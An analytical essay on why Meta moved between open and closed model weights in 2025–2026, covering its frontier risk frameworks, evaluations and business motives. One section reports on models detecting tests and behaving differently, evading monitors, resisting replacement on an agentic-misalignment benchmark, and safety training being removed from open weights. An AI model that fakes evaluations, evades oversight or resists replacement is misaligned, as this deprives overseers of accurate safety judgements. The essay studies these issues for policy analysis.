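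The argument has since become less important. According to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one in October 2026 if not for Muse Spark Open and a model from the American start-up Reflection. Chinese companies did not need Meta's weights by then, which supports Zuckerberg's claim that keeping American models closed would not leave China without good ones. Withholding Meta's model would also do less to prevent misuse, because an attacker could download a Chinese one instead.

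### The Frontier AI Framework of February 2025

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Meta and 15 other companies promised to publish rules for severe AI risks before a summit in Paris the following February. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit.

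The rules covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. For each, Meta named catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent and wrote threat scenarios describing how someone might cause them and what an AI model would have to contribute. Its staff then judged how much a given model would help.

Meta would stop developing a model that reached the critical level, meaning that the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk given how it planned to release the model. A model was at the high level if it gave significant help towards a scenario without making it possible, and Meta would not release it. Meta could release models below the high level.

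In the first section's rule, a large enough gain from openness can outweigh any expected harm. A binding threshold would instead require Meta to withhold any model above it, however large the gain. On paper, then, Meta had accepted that some models were too dangerous to release at any profit, which neither LeCun's views nor a purely commercial policy would require.

*Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary on the rules posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, read them as a promise not to publish the weights of a dangerous model and to protect any paid access to it reasonably well. It also found two weaknesses. First, Meta could avoid ever having to stop development by planning a narrower release, since the critical level applied only if the risk could not be mitigated in "the proposed deployment context". Second, Meta measured how much a model added to what people could already do with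 textbooks, the internet and existing AI models, so it could publish a dangerous model if another company had already published an equally dangerous one.

The second weakness is that, as in the earlier example, Meta compares a model with competitors' models as well as its own, and that baseline moves. The comparison is reasonable in that withholding a model protects nobody if an equivalent is easy to get. But every company can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, the least cautious one sets the standard for all of them.

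### What changed in April 2026

In July 2025, while these rules were still in place, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Meta replaced the rules with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 7 April 2026, the day before it introduced Muse Spark, a closed model.

| Level | Condition in 2025 | Action in 2025 | Condition in 2026 | Action in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
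| Critical | Uniquely enables a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned release | Stop | Same as 2025, or further development could itself contribute substantially to a scenario | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Gives significant help towards a scenario | Do not release | Deployment could contribute substantially to a scenario | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | Gives no significant help | Release | Could not contribute substantially to a scenario | Deploy |

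Meta made the risk levels easier to reach but the consequences of reaching them milder. A model need only be a material factor in an outcome to contribute substantially to it, whereas it must be the essential factor to be uniquely enabling. Meta also removed the words "Stop" and "Do not release". It can now go ahead at any level if it has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

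At the high level, the change is smaller than it looks from the labels, because the 2025 rules also told staff to look for mitigations that would reduce the risk to moderate. The change at the critical level is more serious, because under "Stop" anyone who wanted to continue would have had to justify it, at the moment when a company has the most money at stake. Meta's security rule for critical models also has a commercial exception: Meta promises to protect their weights from theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

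In one respect, the comparison with existing tools became stricter. A catastrophe now counts as new if people could not bring it about without general-purpose AI, even if another company's chatbot already makes it possible. But Meta still defines uplift studies, the experiments that measure how much a model helps people, as giving the control group existing AI models. A team could therefore put an outcome on the list by comparing with a world without general-purpose AI, then test a model by comparing it with existing ones.

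Meta also added a category for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain that ability. One of its two warning signs is that Meta can no longer judge a model's safety before release, perhaps because the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. The other is that a model can disable or evade the systems that monitor it. LeCun had dismissed such fears for years, and Meta adopted this category about three months after he left.

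A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, including a model escaping its developer's control. Several of Meta's other additions, including protection for whistleblowers and reports on models that it uses internally, also match that law. Meta would have had to write something similar even if its leaders thought the whole subject was science fiction, so the additions don't show that its leaders changed their minds.

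### How Meta tests for danger

For cyberattacks, Meta starts with simple hacking exercises, in which a model has to break into one poorly defended machine or solve a self-contained puzzle. If the model solves at least 75 per cent of the tasks in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta treats it as high risk until it has taken harder tests. A model can reach this threshold even if most of its attempts fail. If attempts are independent, a 13 per cent chance of success on each one gives about a 75 per cent chance of at least one success in ten, since 1 − 0.87¹⁰ is roughly 0.75. The harder tests include breaking into a network of many machines without setting off any standard alarms.

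Meta said in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that the same standards applied to open models, paid interfaces and closed models, but the tests differ. For a closed model, Meta considers attackers who can only send it requests, while for an open one it also considers attackers who can train it further. Its own staff train the open model on dangerous subjects to find out how capable it could become.

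This is the right test for open weights, and it makes refusals almost irrelevant. A closed model with dangerous biological knowledge can pass if it refuses nearly every dangerous request and Meta watches for users who keep trying to misuse it. An open model would have to lack that knowledge or keep its safeguards after someone tried to train them away.

This difference mattered for Muse Spark, a closed model. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* of 28 April 2026, the company rated the model without safeguards high risk because it could not rule out that this version would materially help someone carry out one of Meta's chemical or biological scenarios. After adding refusals, detection of repeated misuse and long-term monitoring, Meta rated the product moderate risk or lower and put it into its Meta AI assistant.

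Cyber risk was lower. Muse Spark solved 65.4 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, on its first attempt, but it solved none of the 10 more realistic scenarios in another test.

Meta had given example limits in its framework. The table compares them with the scores of Muse Spark and three rival models. BioTIER measures how often a system refuses or safely answers questions relevant to biological weapons, MASK measures honesty under pressure, and Agentic Misalignment measures harmful behaviour, such as resisting replacement, when an AI agent's goals conflict with its operator's.

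| Test | Meta's example limit | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | At least 80% | 98.0% | 75.4% | 95.4% | 59.2% |
| MASK | At least 40% | 89.1% | 90.3% | 83.4% | 44.1% |
| Agentic Misalignment | At most 50% | 47.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 51.4% |

Muse Spark had the best BioTIER score, but Meta ran that test on the whole deployed system, including filters that a person who downloads the weights doesn't have to use. On Agentic Misalignment, Muse Spark passed by 2.3 percentage points, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did not misbehave at all. Meta published the limit the day before it introduced the model, so it may well have known the score when it chose the limit. With a limit of 10 per cent, Muse Spark would have failed and two of its three rivals would still have passed.

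Meta did invite outside testing, and published an awkward result. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before. The company then found that this awareness had some effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to launch. Meta acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make the whole set of results look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out.

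### Who decides whether a model has passed

Under the April 2026 rules, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign a model's risk level. Either may then ask for more tests, demand more safeguards or approve deployment. The director reports to the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who also runs the laboratory that builds the models and therefore has a strong interest in the decision. The board's role is to oversee generally whether Meta's products comply with regulations.

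Zuckerberg announced in his August essay that the independent directors would have new power to approve the safety criteria. If they had to approve a limit before seeing a model's scores, nobody could set the limit to suit that model. The directors will also review each release, but Zuckerberg did not say whether a negative review would block it. They depend on the laboratory for evidence unless they hire their own experts.

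He had a reason to offer this that was unrelated to catastrophic risk. By August 2026 governments were considering outside control of AI releases, and a company that can point to its own board has a better case against such control. The essay opposes slowing American releases "even by a month" and encourages other companies to adopt similar boards. The arrangement may still be sincere, but someone who completely doubted catastrophic risk would also have had reason to propose it.

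Outside checks may soon matter more. Meta was among the companies that accepted a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the companies committed to internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by boards, and the administration might later make these commitments binding.

### The assessment of Muse Spark Open

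Meta assessed the closed Muse Spark 1.1 under the April rules, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. For Muse Spark Open, the published version of Muse Spark 1.2, it used a newer set called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, the third name it has given these rules in 20 months.

In its announcement, Meta wrote that it had evaluated the model for the most severe risks and that "it met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It mentioned additional safety training and "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It gave no scores there, but referred readers to the model card on Hugging Face for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon". It did not mention the board's review.

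The announcement leaves a puzzle. In April Meta had rated the first Muse Spark high risk for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and it relied partly on monitoring that it cannot carry out on other people's computers. Six months later it published the weights of a newer version. There are several ways in which this could be consistent:

- Meta may have removed dangerous knowledge from the open version, for example by filtering its training data.
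- It may have found safety training that survives attempts to remove it.
- Further tests may have shown that the April rating was too cautious. Meta had said only that it could not rule out the danger.
- The new framework may set a different threshold, or give more weight to what other open models can already do.

Removing dangerous knowledge would probably make the model worse at ordinary biology, so Meta would have given up some capability for safety. Changing the threshold would have required no such sacrifice. The additional safety training that Meta described does not by itself show which it did, since Volkov removed ordinary safety training in half an hour.

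Meta's April results make the last possibility at least plausible. Meta tested Muse Spark on the steps at which people trying to make weapons usually fail, and compared it with three unnamed open-source models. The best of those scored 56.3 per cent on biological threats, against 50.0 for Muse Spark, and the two tied at 92.0 on carrying out an operation. Muse Spark did better on chemical threats, with 66.7 per cent against 53.3. If attackers could already download a model about as helpful as Meta's, publishing another would add little to the danger. Lambert's count of strong Chinese models also supports this possibility.

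The order of publication is harder to defend. Meta dated its full report on the closed Muse Spark 20 days after introducing the model. That delay did limited damage because Meta could have changed or withdrawn the product if readers had found a mistake. With Muse Spark Open, people could download the weights before the full report was available, so an outside expert who found an error in the report would have been too late to stop the release. Meta would have lost little by publishing the report first and the weights a few weeks later, unless it was in a hurry to beat competitors.

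The smaller Muse Glimmer is less of a problem because its model card, reproduced in *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. That rating is unsurprising for a model that runs on one consumer graphics card.

### Models that Meta has held back

Meta has not publicly identified any model that it withheld or delayed because of its written thresholds. The nearest case is Muse Spark, a closed model whose high rating required Meta to add safeguards before launch. Adding them may have taken time, but Meta still launched the model.

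Meta had held models back for safety before it had any thresholds. When it released Llama 2 in July 2023, it held back the 34-billion-parameter version but published larger and smaller ones. Its researchers said they had not had time to "sufficiently red team" it, meaning to attack it deliberately to find dangerous behaviour. A month earlier, Meta had announced Voicebox, which could imitate a person's voice from a two-second recording, but had declined to publish the model or its code because of the risk of misuse.

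These decisions show that Meta's staff could act on worries about harm even when Zuckerberg and LeCun were most enthusiastic about openness. They do not show much about catastrophic risk, since the danger with Voicebox was fraud and impersonation, which could have embarrassed a company that owns several social networks. Neither decision set Meta back much, because it released Llama 2 in three other sizes and was not relying on Voicebox to catch up with OpenAI.

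The case of Muse Wonder, the stronger model that Meta kept closed in October 2026, involves more money but is harder to interpret. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang mentioned both security and performance when he discussed Meta's plans. Meta also sells access to Muse Wonder. A company with a paid interface can sell access to a model that fails its test for open weights, so obeying the threshold may even increase revenue. In February 2025 Meta had no such business, and keeping a Llama model closed would have given up the benefits of openness for few sales. The written rules would have been a better test of its leaders' beliefs then, but no Llama model is known to have reached the high level.

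Outside assessors have given Meta limited credit for the rules. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, gave Meta an F in its safety index of December 2024 and a D in July 2025, after Meta had published its first framework. The institute is not neutral about open weights, but it graded Anthropic and OpenAI on the same scale and gave them a C+ and a C in the 2025 index.

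## Llama 4, the new laboratory and the closed Muse Spark, 2025 to mid-2026

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 almost as freely as Llama 3, two months after promising to withhold any model it classed as high risk. A year later it launched its next flagship model, Muse Spark, without releasing the weights. Between the two launches, Llama 4 disappointed developers, Zuckerberg put a new laboratory in charge of Meta's models, LeCun left, and the company started preparing to sell access to its models. Any of these could have contributed to the change, so the order in which they happened matters.

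### Llama 4 and its benchmark entry

Meta released two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. The larger one, Maverick, has 400 billion weights but uses only 17 billion of them for each word it produces, so it takes less computing to run than its size suggests. Meta also announced Behemoth, a model with nearly 2 trillion weights. Meta was still training Behemoth but had already used its outputs to help train the two smaller models.

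A dispute soon began over LMArena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Meta advertised a score of 1,417 for Maverick, second only to a Google model. The score belonged to a version tuned for conversation, as Meta disclosed in a note to its announcement, and people could not download that version. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, then tested the published version, which came 32nd. Shivalika Singh and colleagues later found, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), that Meta had privately tried 27 versions on the site before the launch, and when a company picks the best of that many, the winning score is partly due to luck.

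Some people also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on the answers to standard tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle, whose group had built it, replied on X that this was "simply not true and we would never do that" (Fortune, 2026). In January 2026, after leaving Meta, LeCun told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different versions of the model for different tests, which is selective reporting and a lesser offence than training on the answers.

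Openness made the exaggeration easier to expose, since anyone could download Maverick and try it. Meta also gained little from giving away a weak model. Outsiders write tools for a model, or find cheaper ways to run it, when they expect many people to use it, and by spring 2025 developers could choose good free models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba instead. G, the gain from openness in the first section's rule, had fallen for a reason unrelated to danger or lost sales.

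### Behemoth and the new laboratory

Meta finished training Behemoth but never released it. Engineers doubted that it improved enough on earlier versions, according to Mezha, a technology news site, and Meta repeatedly postponed the launch. The reason given in the reports is poor performance, with no suggestion that the model was too dangerous. Behemoth is therefore a case of Meta withholding a model to avoid another embarrassment while its official policy was still to publish.

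Zuckerberg responded to Llama 4 by buying into Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent non-voting stake and hired Scale AI's co-founder Alexandr Wang as Meta's first chief AI officer, Fortune (2026) reported. MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* puts Scale AI's valuation at $29 billion. Within weeks, Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs, headed by Wang, who was 28.

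Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck*, which introduces Wang's first interview about the laboratory's work, calls him Zuckerberg's "rescue plan" for a company losing ground in the AI race. LeCun, who lost out in the change, gave the *Financial Times* a similar account, saying that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved in Llama 4 and had sidelined the whole generative AI group. In both accounts, the new leadership was a result of Meta's earlier failure.

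Meta then tried to hire researchers from its competitors. M.G. Siegler, an investor who writes the newsletter Spyglass, noted in *A Personal Read of 'Personal Superintelligence'* that Meta was offering some of them tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and that a number had refused. In February 2024 Zuckerberg had told investors that open work helped Meta recruit the best people. Researchers who valued openness highly would not have needed such sums, so that benefit had either been smaller than he thought or worn off, which lowered G further.

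About two weeks after the laboratory opened, *The New York Times* reported that its leaders were reconsidering openness. OODA Loop's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes* cites two people with knowledge of the matter, who said a small group that included Wang had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* says that testing of Behemoth had reportedly stopped when the laboratory opened, and that Zuckerberg would have to approve any change. A Meta spokesperson said the company's position was "unchanged" and that "we plan to continue releasing leading open source models".

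Dropping Behemoth and keeping its successor closed were separate decisions, since Meta could have abandoned a disappointing model and still published the next one. The new leaders evidently saw a case for keeping the next model closed, and they discussed it before they had a model of their own to test for danger or to sell.

### What Zuckerberg told the public and investors

Zuckerberg addressed the subject twice on 30 July 2025. In a short public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He wanted everyone to have a personal version to help them pursue their own goals, and contrasted this with unnamed companies that he said wanted to automate all valuable work centrally. He also wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", so Meta would have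 to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source".

Zuckerberg named no model, test or level of danger, and did not mention competition as a reason for care. Later that day, an analyst on Meta's earnings call asked whether his thinking about openness had changed. According to the transcript in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*, he said it had not particularly changed, and that Meta had always published some models and kept others. But he was cautious because some models were now so large that they were "just not practical for a lot of other people to use", and he wondered whether publishing them would be "primarily helping competitors". He then raised safety, referring back to his letter.

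In his letter, Zuckerberg gave the public one reason, safety. A few hours later he gave investors two, with competition first. The safety reason may still have been sincere, since people normally tell shareholders about the things that affect shareholders, and he did raise safety with them too. But anyone who read only the letter would have missed the competitive motive.

His point about size has some logic. At one byte per weight, a model like Behemoth would fill about 2 terabytes, and hardly anyone except cloud companies and other AI developers could run it. Students and hobbyists could not look for cheaper ways to run a model that did not fit on their machines, so Meta would gain less from their work. A competitor with a data centre could still study it. Large size therefore lowers G without lowering L, the value of the lead that competitors can copy.

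But Llama 3.1 had also been too large for most people to run, and Meta had published it anyway. In 2024 Zuckerberg had dismissed worries about helping competitors, arguing that publishing any one model would not give away a massive advantage. A year later he shared those worries, even though Meta had fallen further behind and had less of an advantage to protect. The change makes more sense if he was thinking about the models he expected his new team to build.

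Siegler took the letter to mean the end of open releases of Meta's best work. He found it strange that Meta raised safety only after the Llama strategy had failed, and not earlier, when much of the industry objected to Llama. That is a little unfair to Zuckerberg, who had said in 2023 and again in 2024 that he might withhold a sufficiently advanced model. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, recalled the 2024 statement and called it "wiggle room".

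Other developers had also given him new reasons for concern. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons, and OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent on 17 July, less than two weeks before the letter. Both companies sell closed models and were ahead of Meta. An executive who planned to catch up with them could reasonably expect to have the same problem within a year.

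### LeCun leaves

According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, LeCun told Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving and announced it publicly that month. Since the reorganisation he had reported to Wang, who was 37 years younger and had never run a research laboratory. LeCun told the *Financial Times* that Wang learned fast but had no experience of research or of what attracts and repels researchers. He also said that some people at Meta would have liked him to stop saying publicly that language models were a dead end.

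LeCun said in his announcement that he was leaving to build systems that understand the physical world. He thought an independent company could do more with them because many of their uses lay outside Meta's business. According to Dina, he argued at a Paris conference in July 2026 that a four-year-old has learned more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. Meta was meanwhile putting most of its effort into bigger chatbots.

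He did not present his resignation as a protest against closed models. The laboratory's leaders had been discussing closed models since July, so his departure cannot have started the change, but it removed the person at Meta who had argued against them the longest. His account also does not suggest that he lost an argument about catastrophic risk. He thought that Wang's team was working on the wrong technology, so he had little reason to fear what it would build.

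Bloomberg reported in December that Meta might close its next model, code-named Avocado, and sell access to it. It also reported that Wang's team had used open models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba to train Avocado. Meta was therefore benefiting from its competitors' published weights while considering whether to stop publishing its own, although Zuckerberg had argued in 2024 that Meta gained most when the industry built on Meta's technology.

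### Muse Spark, April 2026

Two days before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually. It first wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and make sure they did not "add new levels of safety risk". Wang had indicated that some of the largest models would stay closed. He reportedly thought Meta could spread access to AI more widely than Anthropic and OpenAI, which were concentrating on governments and businesses, and could give developers an American open model. Axios called the approach a hedge because Meta would be open enough to win over developers while staying closed where it thought its biggest models gave it an edge.

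Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Anyone could use it free in the Meta AI app, and selected developers got a private preview of an API for using it in their own programs. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gives no reason for withholding the weights. Zuckerberg promised on Threads that the Muse family would include "new open source models", as Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported. Meta kept that promise with the small Muse Glimmer in August and a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in October.

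The best safety argument for withholding the weights is that Meta rated the model's chemical and biological risk as high without safeguards. Meta judged the more powerful Contemplating mode, in which several copies of the model work on a problem at once, safe enough as "a chat interface within Meta AI", where the company controls the filters and monitoring. Meta therefore had good reason not to release the model's weights in April 2026, whatever its commercial plans.

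Meta's competitive reason for keeping Muse Spark closed was weaker. The model scored 42.8 per cent on a hard health benchmark, slightly above GPT-5.4 and far above Anthropic's and Google's models, according to Fortune. But Meta acknowledged that it lagged in coding and long autonomous tasks. By the reasoning of Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, a company in that position loses little by releasing its weights. To keep the model closed and still accept that reasoning, he would have had to expect the next models to compete differently, or to care about something other than the lead.

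Competitors might have wanted Meta's new training method. Meta wrote that it had rebuilt its process over nine months and could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. Muse Spark's weights would have revealed the model's structure, but not the choice of training data or most of the other improvements. Competitors could also have distilled a downloaded copy on any scale, whereas Meta can limit or cut off API customers.

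In 2024 Zuckerberg had hoped that outsiders might find ways to run Meta's models 10 per cent more cheaply. The tenfold improvement was in training costs, not running costs, and Llama 4 was an easy model to improve on. Even so, seeing his own staff make a gain of that size would probably have left him less impressed by what volunteers might contribute.

### Muse Spark 1.1 and the paid API

In July 2026 Meta opened the Meta Model API to developers in the United States, offering Muse Spark 1.1. Zuckerberg wrote on X that Meta was focusing on strong models "at very low cost". *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes the API as Meta's first paid access to its models. Meta charged $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written. *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026) states that the API works with the software that developers already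 use for OpenAI's models, so a customer could switch suppliers by changing little more than an address and a key.

This removed a premise of the July 2024 letter. Zuckerberg had argued that Meta could afford to publish Llama because, unlike OpenAI, it did not sell access to models. From July 2026 it did. If Meta had published the weights of Muse Spark 1.1, anyone who downloaded them could have run the model without paying Meta, and cloud companies could have offered it for less than Meta charged. S, the sales that a company gives up by publishing, was no longer close to zero.

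Meta's income from the model was still small beside its other income. Someone who sends the model 10,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back pays about 1.7 cents. Meta would need about 60 billion such requests to take in $1 billion, which would have covered about 3 per cent of its capital spending in the second quarter of 2026.

Meta (2026) reported $31.08 billion of that spending in three months, about four-fifths of the $37 billion to $40 billion it had expected to spend in all of 2024.

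| Second quarter, billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 47.5 | 60.8 |
| Advertising revenue | 46.6 | 59.4 |
| Research and development | 12.9 | 21.7 |
| Capital spending | 17.0 | 31.1 |
| Free cash flow | 8.5 | 0.8 |
| Share buybacks | 10.2 | 0 |

Meta's operations brought in $31.86 billion in cash during the quarter. Its free cash flow, which is what remained after capital spending, was $784 million, 91 per cent less than a year earlier. Meta also borrowed about $25 billion that quarter. Its shares fell by 4.2 per cent after the results, Fortune (2026) reported, but the results also included $2.4 billion in legal charges, which may have contributed to the fall. Zuckerberg said in the announcement that AI was "opening the door to entirely new enterprise opportunities".

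A company that spends half its revenue on equipment has an obvious reason to look for new customers, and Meta knew well before Muse Spark that its spending would be high. In January 2026 it forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, and by July it expected $130 billion to $145 billion. But higher spending also strengthens the old argument for openness, because outsiders' improvements could save Meta more money. A saving of 1 per cent of capital spending would have been worth about $400 million in 2024 and at least $1.3 billion in 2026. High spending is therefore a reason to keep weights private only if managers expect to gain more from sales than from other people's improvements.

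Advertising still brought in almost 98 per cent of Meta's revenue, as it had when Zuckerberg wrote the 2024 letter, so in keeping Muse Spark closed he was protecting a business of selling access to models that hardly existed yet. Selling Muse Spark at a low price also lets Meta keep part of its earlier strategy. It forces competitors' prices down, much as a free Llama was supposed to do, which benefits Meta if cheap models increase demand for its apps and advertisements. Meta also collects the revenue from the sales.

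In April, the company found that Muse Spark could not carry out Meta's cyberattack scenarios by itself. But three months later, Meta could not rule out a high level of risk from version 1.1 in cybersecurity or in chemistry and biology until it had added safeguards. Meta published this finding, its strongest safety reason so far for keeping its weights private, in the same week that it acquired a clear commercial reason to do so.

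On a widely used index of model ability, however, Muse Spark 1.1 tied with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which usually publishes its weights. Such a rival weakens the safety reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. It also limits what Meta could charge, because customers could run GLM-5.2 instead.

### What Wang had written about weights

Three months before he joined Meta, Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argued at length against publishing dangerous models (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). He wrote it with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google. The paper treated advanced AI as a national security problem comparable to nuclear weapons. It proposed that states should deter one another from seizing a dominant lead in AI by threatening to sabotage any project that tried, compete through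 their economies and armed forces, and keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

The last of these proposals covers model weights. The three men feared that widely available AI hackers and virologists would "lower barriers for rogue actors to cause catastrophe". They rejected the argument that the United States should keep releasing its most advanced weights openly because AI helps defenders more than attackers. They firmly opposed open models with the skills of an expert virologist, and argued that publishing dangerous weights could be worse than having them stolen.

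The number of recipients explains that last claim. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that any group holding the weights has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using them for a catastrophic attack. If one government steals the weights and keeps them to itself, the chance of an attack is 0.1 per cent. If 1,000 groups download them and act independently, the chance that at least one attacks is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

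Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that Chinese spies could steal closed models anyway. That argument does not answer Hendrycks and his co-authors, who were worried about people who could never break into a laboratory but could easily download a model's weights.

The strategy is better evidence of Wang's beliefs than anything he has said at Meta, because he had no job there to defend when it appeared. But it suited his business at the time. Scale AI worked for the American military and for developers of closed models, and a company like that benefits when officials treat AI as a national security matter. Wang also signed the whole text jointly with two co-authors, so outsiders can't tell which passages he cared about most.

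He was not against open weights in general, either. In November 2024 Scale AI had announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 adapted for American military and intelligence work, which it could build only because Meta had published the weights. The views Axios attributed to him in April 2026 are compatible with the strategy paper, since Meta could publish models that add little danger and keep the strongest closed. But they are equally compatible with a policy of keeping whatever sells best closed, because the strongest model is usually both the most dangerous and the most valuable.

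Wang's published views also don't explain the discussions of July 2025 well. Behemoth was a disappointing model, far below an expert virologist's level of skill, and nothing in *Superintelligence Strategy* would have required Meta to withhold it. If Wang argued for a closed successor because of the danger, he was thinking about models that did not exist yet. No published account of the discussions records him making that argument.

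### Which reading the order of events favours

The table lists each step and the part of the rule from the first section that that step most likely changed. As before, p is the leader's estimate of the chance of a disaster.

| Date | What happened | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Developers are disappointed by Llama 4 | Lower gain from openness (G) |
| June 2025 | Zuckerberg hires Wang | Higher p, if Zuckerberg listens to him |
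| July 2025 | Wang's group discusses a closed model; Zuckerberg mentions help to competitors | Higher value on a future lead (L) |
| November 2025 | LeCun resigns | Slightly higher p, as a sceptic leaves |
| December 2025 | Bloomberg reports a plan to sell access | Higher expected sales (S) |
| April 2026 | Meta cannot rule out high chemical and biological risk | Higher p |
| July 2026 | Meta opens its paid API; cyber risk also rises | Higher S and higher p |

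The laboratory's leaders were discussing a closed model nine months before Meta reported a high risk rating for one, and Bloomberg had described the commercial plan four months before that rating. If safety concerns had driven the retreat, one would expect Meta to have found the danger first. Meta may have anticipated it, since Anthropic and OpenAI had given warnings, and Zuckerberg's letter supports that. But a company worried mainly about danger would probably have given that as its reason on the day it launched Muse Spark, when it had test results to cite and the explanation would have reflected well on it.

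The commercial explanation fits the order of events better. A failure made openness less rewarding, then Meta made a very large investment on which it needed a return, and finally it offered a paid product. Zuckerberg talked to investors about competition before Meta had anything to sell, and Meta made a private version of the API available the day it released its first closed model. In April 2024, he had told Dwarkesh Patel that the decision to publish would be harder if the model itself became the product.

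But in the same interview he had said that Meta would withhold a model after a "qualitative change" in what it could do. By the summer of 2026 both of his conditions had arguably been met, so his earlier account of how he would decide does not show which one he acted on.

The timing best fits the explanation that new leaders brought new beliefs, since the discussions began within weeks of Wang's arrival. Wang is a fair example of the worried newcomer imagined in the first section, but that test required the business to stay the same, and it changed. He was also more a replacement for Al-Dahle than for LeCun, who had not been in charge of Llama, and Al-Dahle's opinion of catastrophic risk is not on record.

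When several causes change together, even a complete list of them may not show which one made the difference. In the first section's example, the calm leader gains 100 from openness and faces costs of 10 in lost sales, 20 in lost lead and 10 in expected harm, so he publishes. If one of these costs rises by 35, the total goes from 40 to 75 and he still publishes. If two rise by 35, the total is 110 and he stops. If all three do, the total is 145, and he would have stopped even if any one of them had not risen. Asked whether Meta would have published if the cost in lost sales had not risen, he could truthfully answer no, and he could give the same answer about the expected harm.

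The causes were also linked. Zuckerberg hired Wang because Llama 4 had failed, and Wang had just argued in public against releasing dangerous weights. An email showing that Wang had persuaded Zuckerberg, on safety grounds, not to release Muse Spark's weights would be good evidence that belief had affected the decision. But Wang would not have been at Meta to persuade him if Llama 4 had succeeded.

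## The return to open weights, August to October 2026

On 10 August 2026 Meta released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay on who should control superintelligence. In October Meta released the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, three days after announcing a stronger model that it kept closed. Since the Llama releases, Meta had begun selling access to its models and had hired a chief AI officer who had argued in print against publishing dangerous weights, so its earlier reasons for openness can't be assumed to apply unchanged to the 2026 releases.

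### Zuckerberg's argument for a balance of power

Zuckerberg argues that because people want different things, any single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others' and so could not be benevolent to everyone. He calls the hope of perfecting one such system "fundamentally flawed". He would rather have many people and institutions with competing interests limit one another, which he thinks is what keeps democracies safe.

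He illustrates this with a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had such a lawyer, they would win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, the result would depend more on the merits than it does today, when some people can afford much better lawyers than others. He makes the same argument about hacking. Someone with the only superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to repair their own systems.

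The essay, which Meta published on its website, also has a section on existential risk, where Zuckerberg accepts that AI might gain so much power that it "puts humanity in peril". He rejects the usual answer, that a few careful laboratories should guard the strongest systems until they know how to make them safe. He thinks this would produce the thing people ought to fear, a system that no other system can check. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said he was "personally more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others raise.

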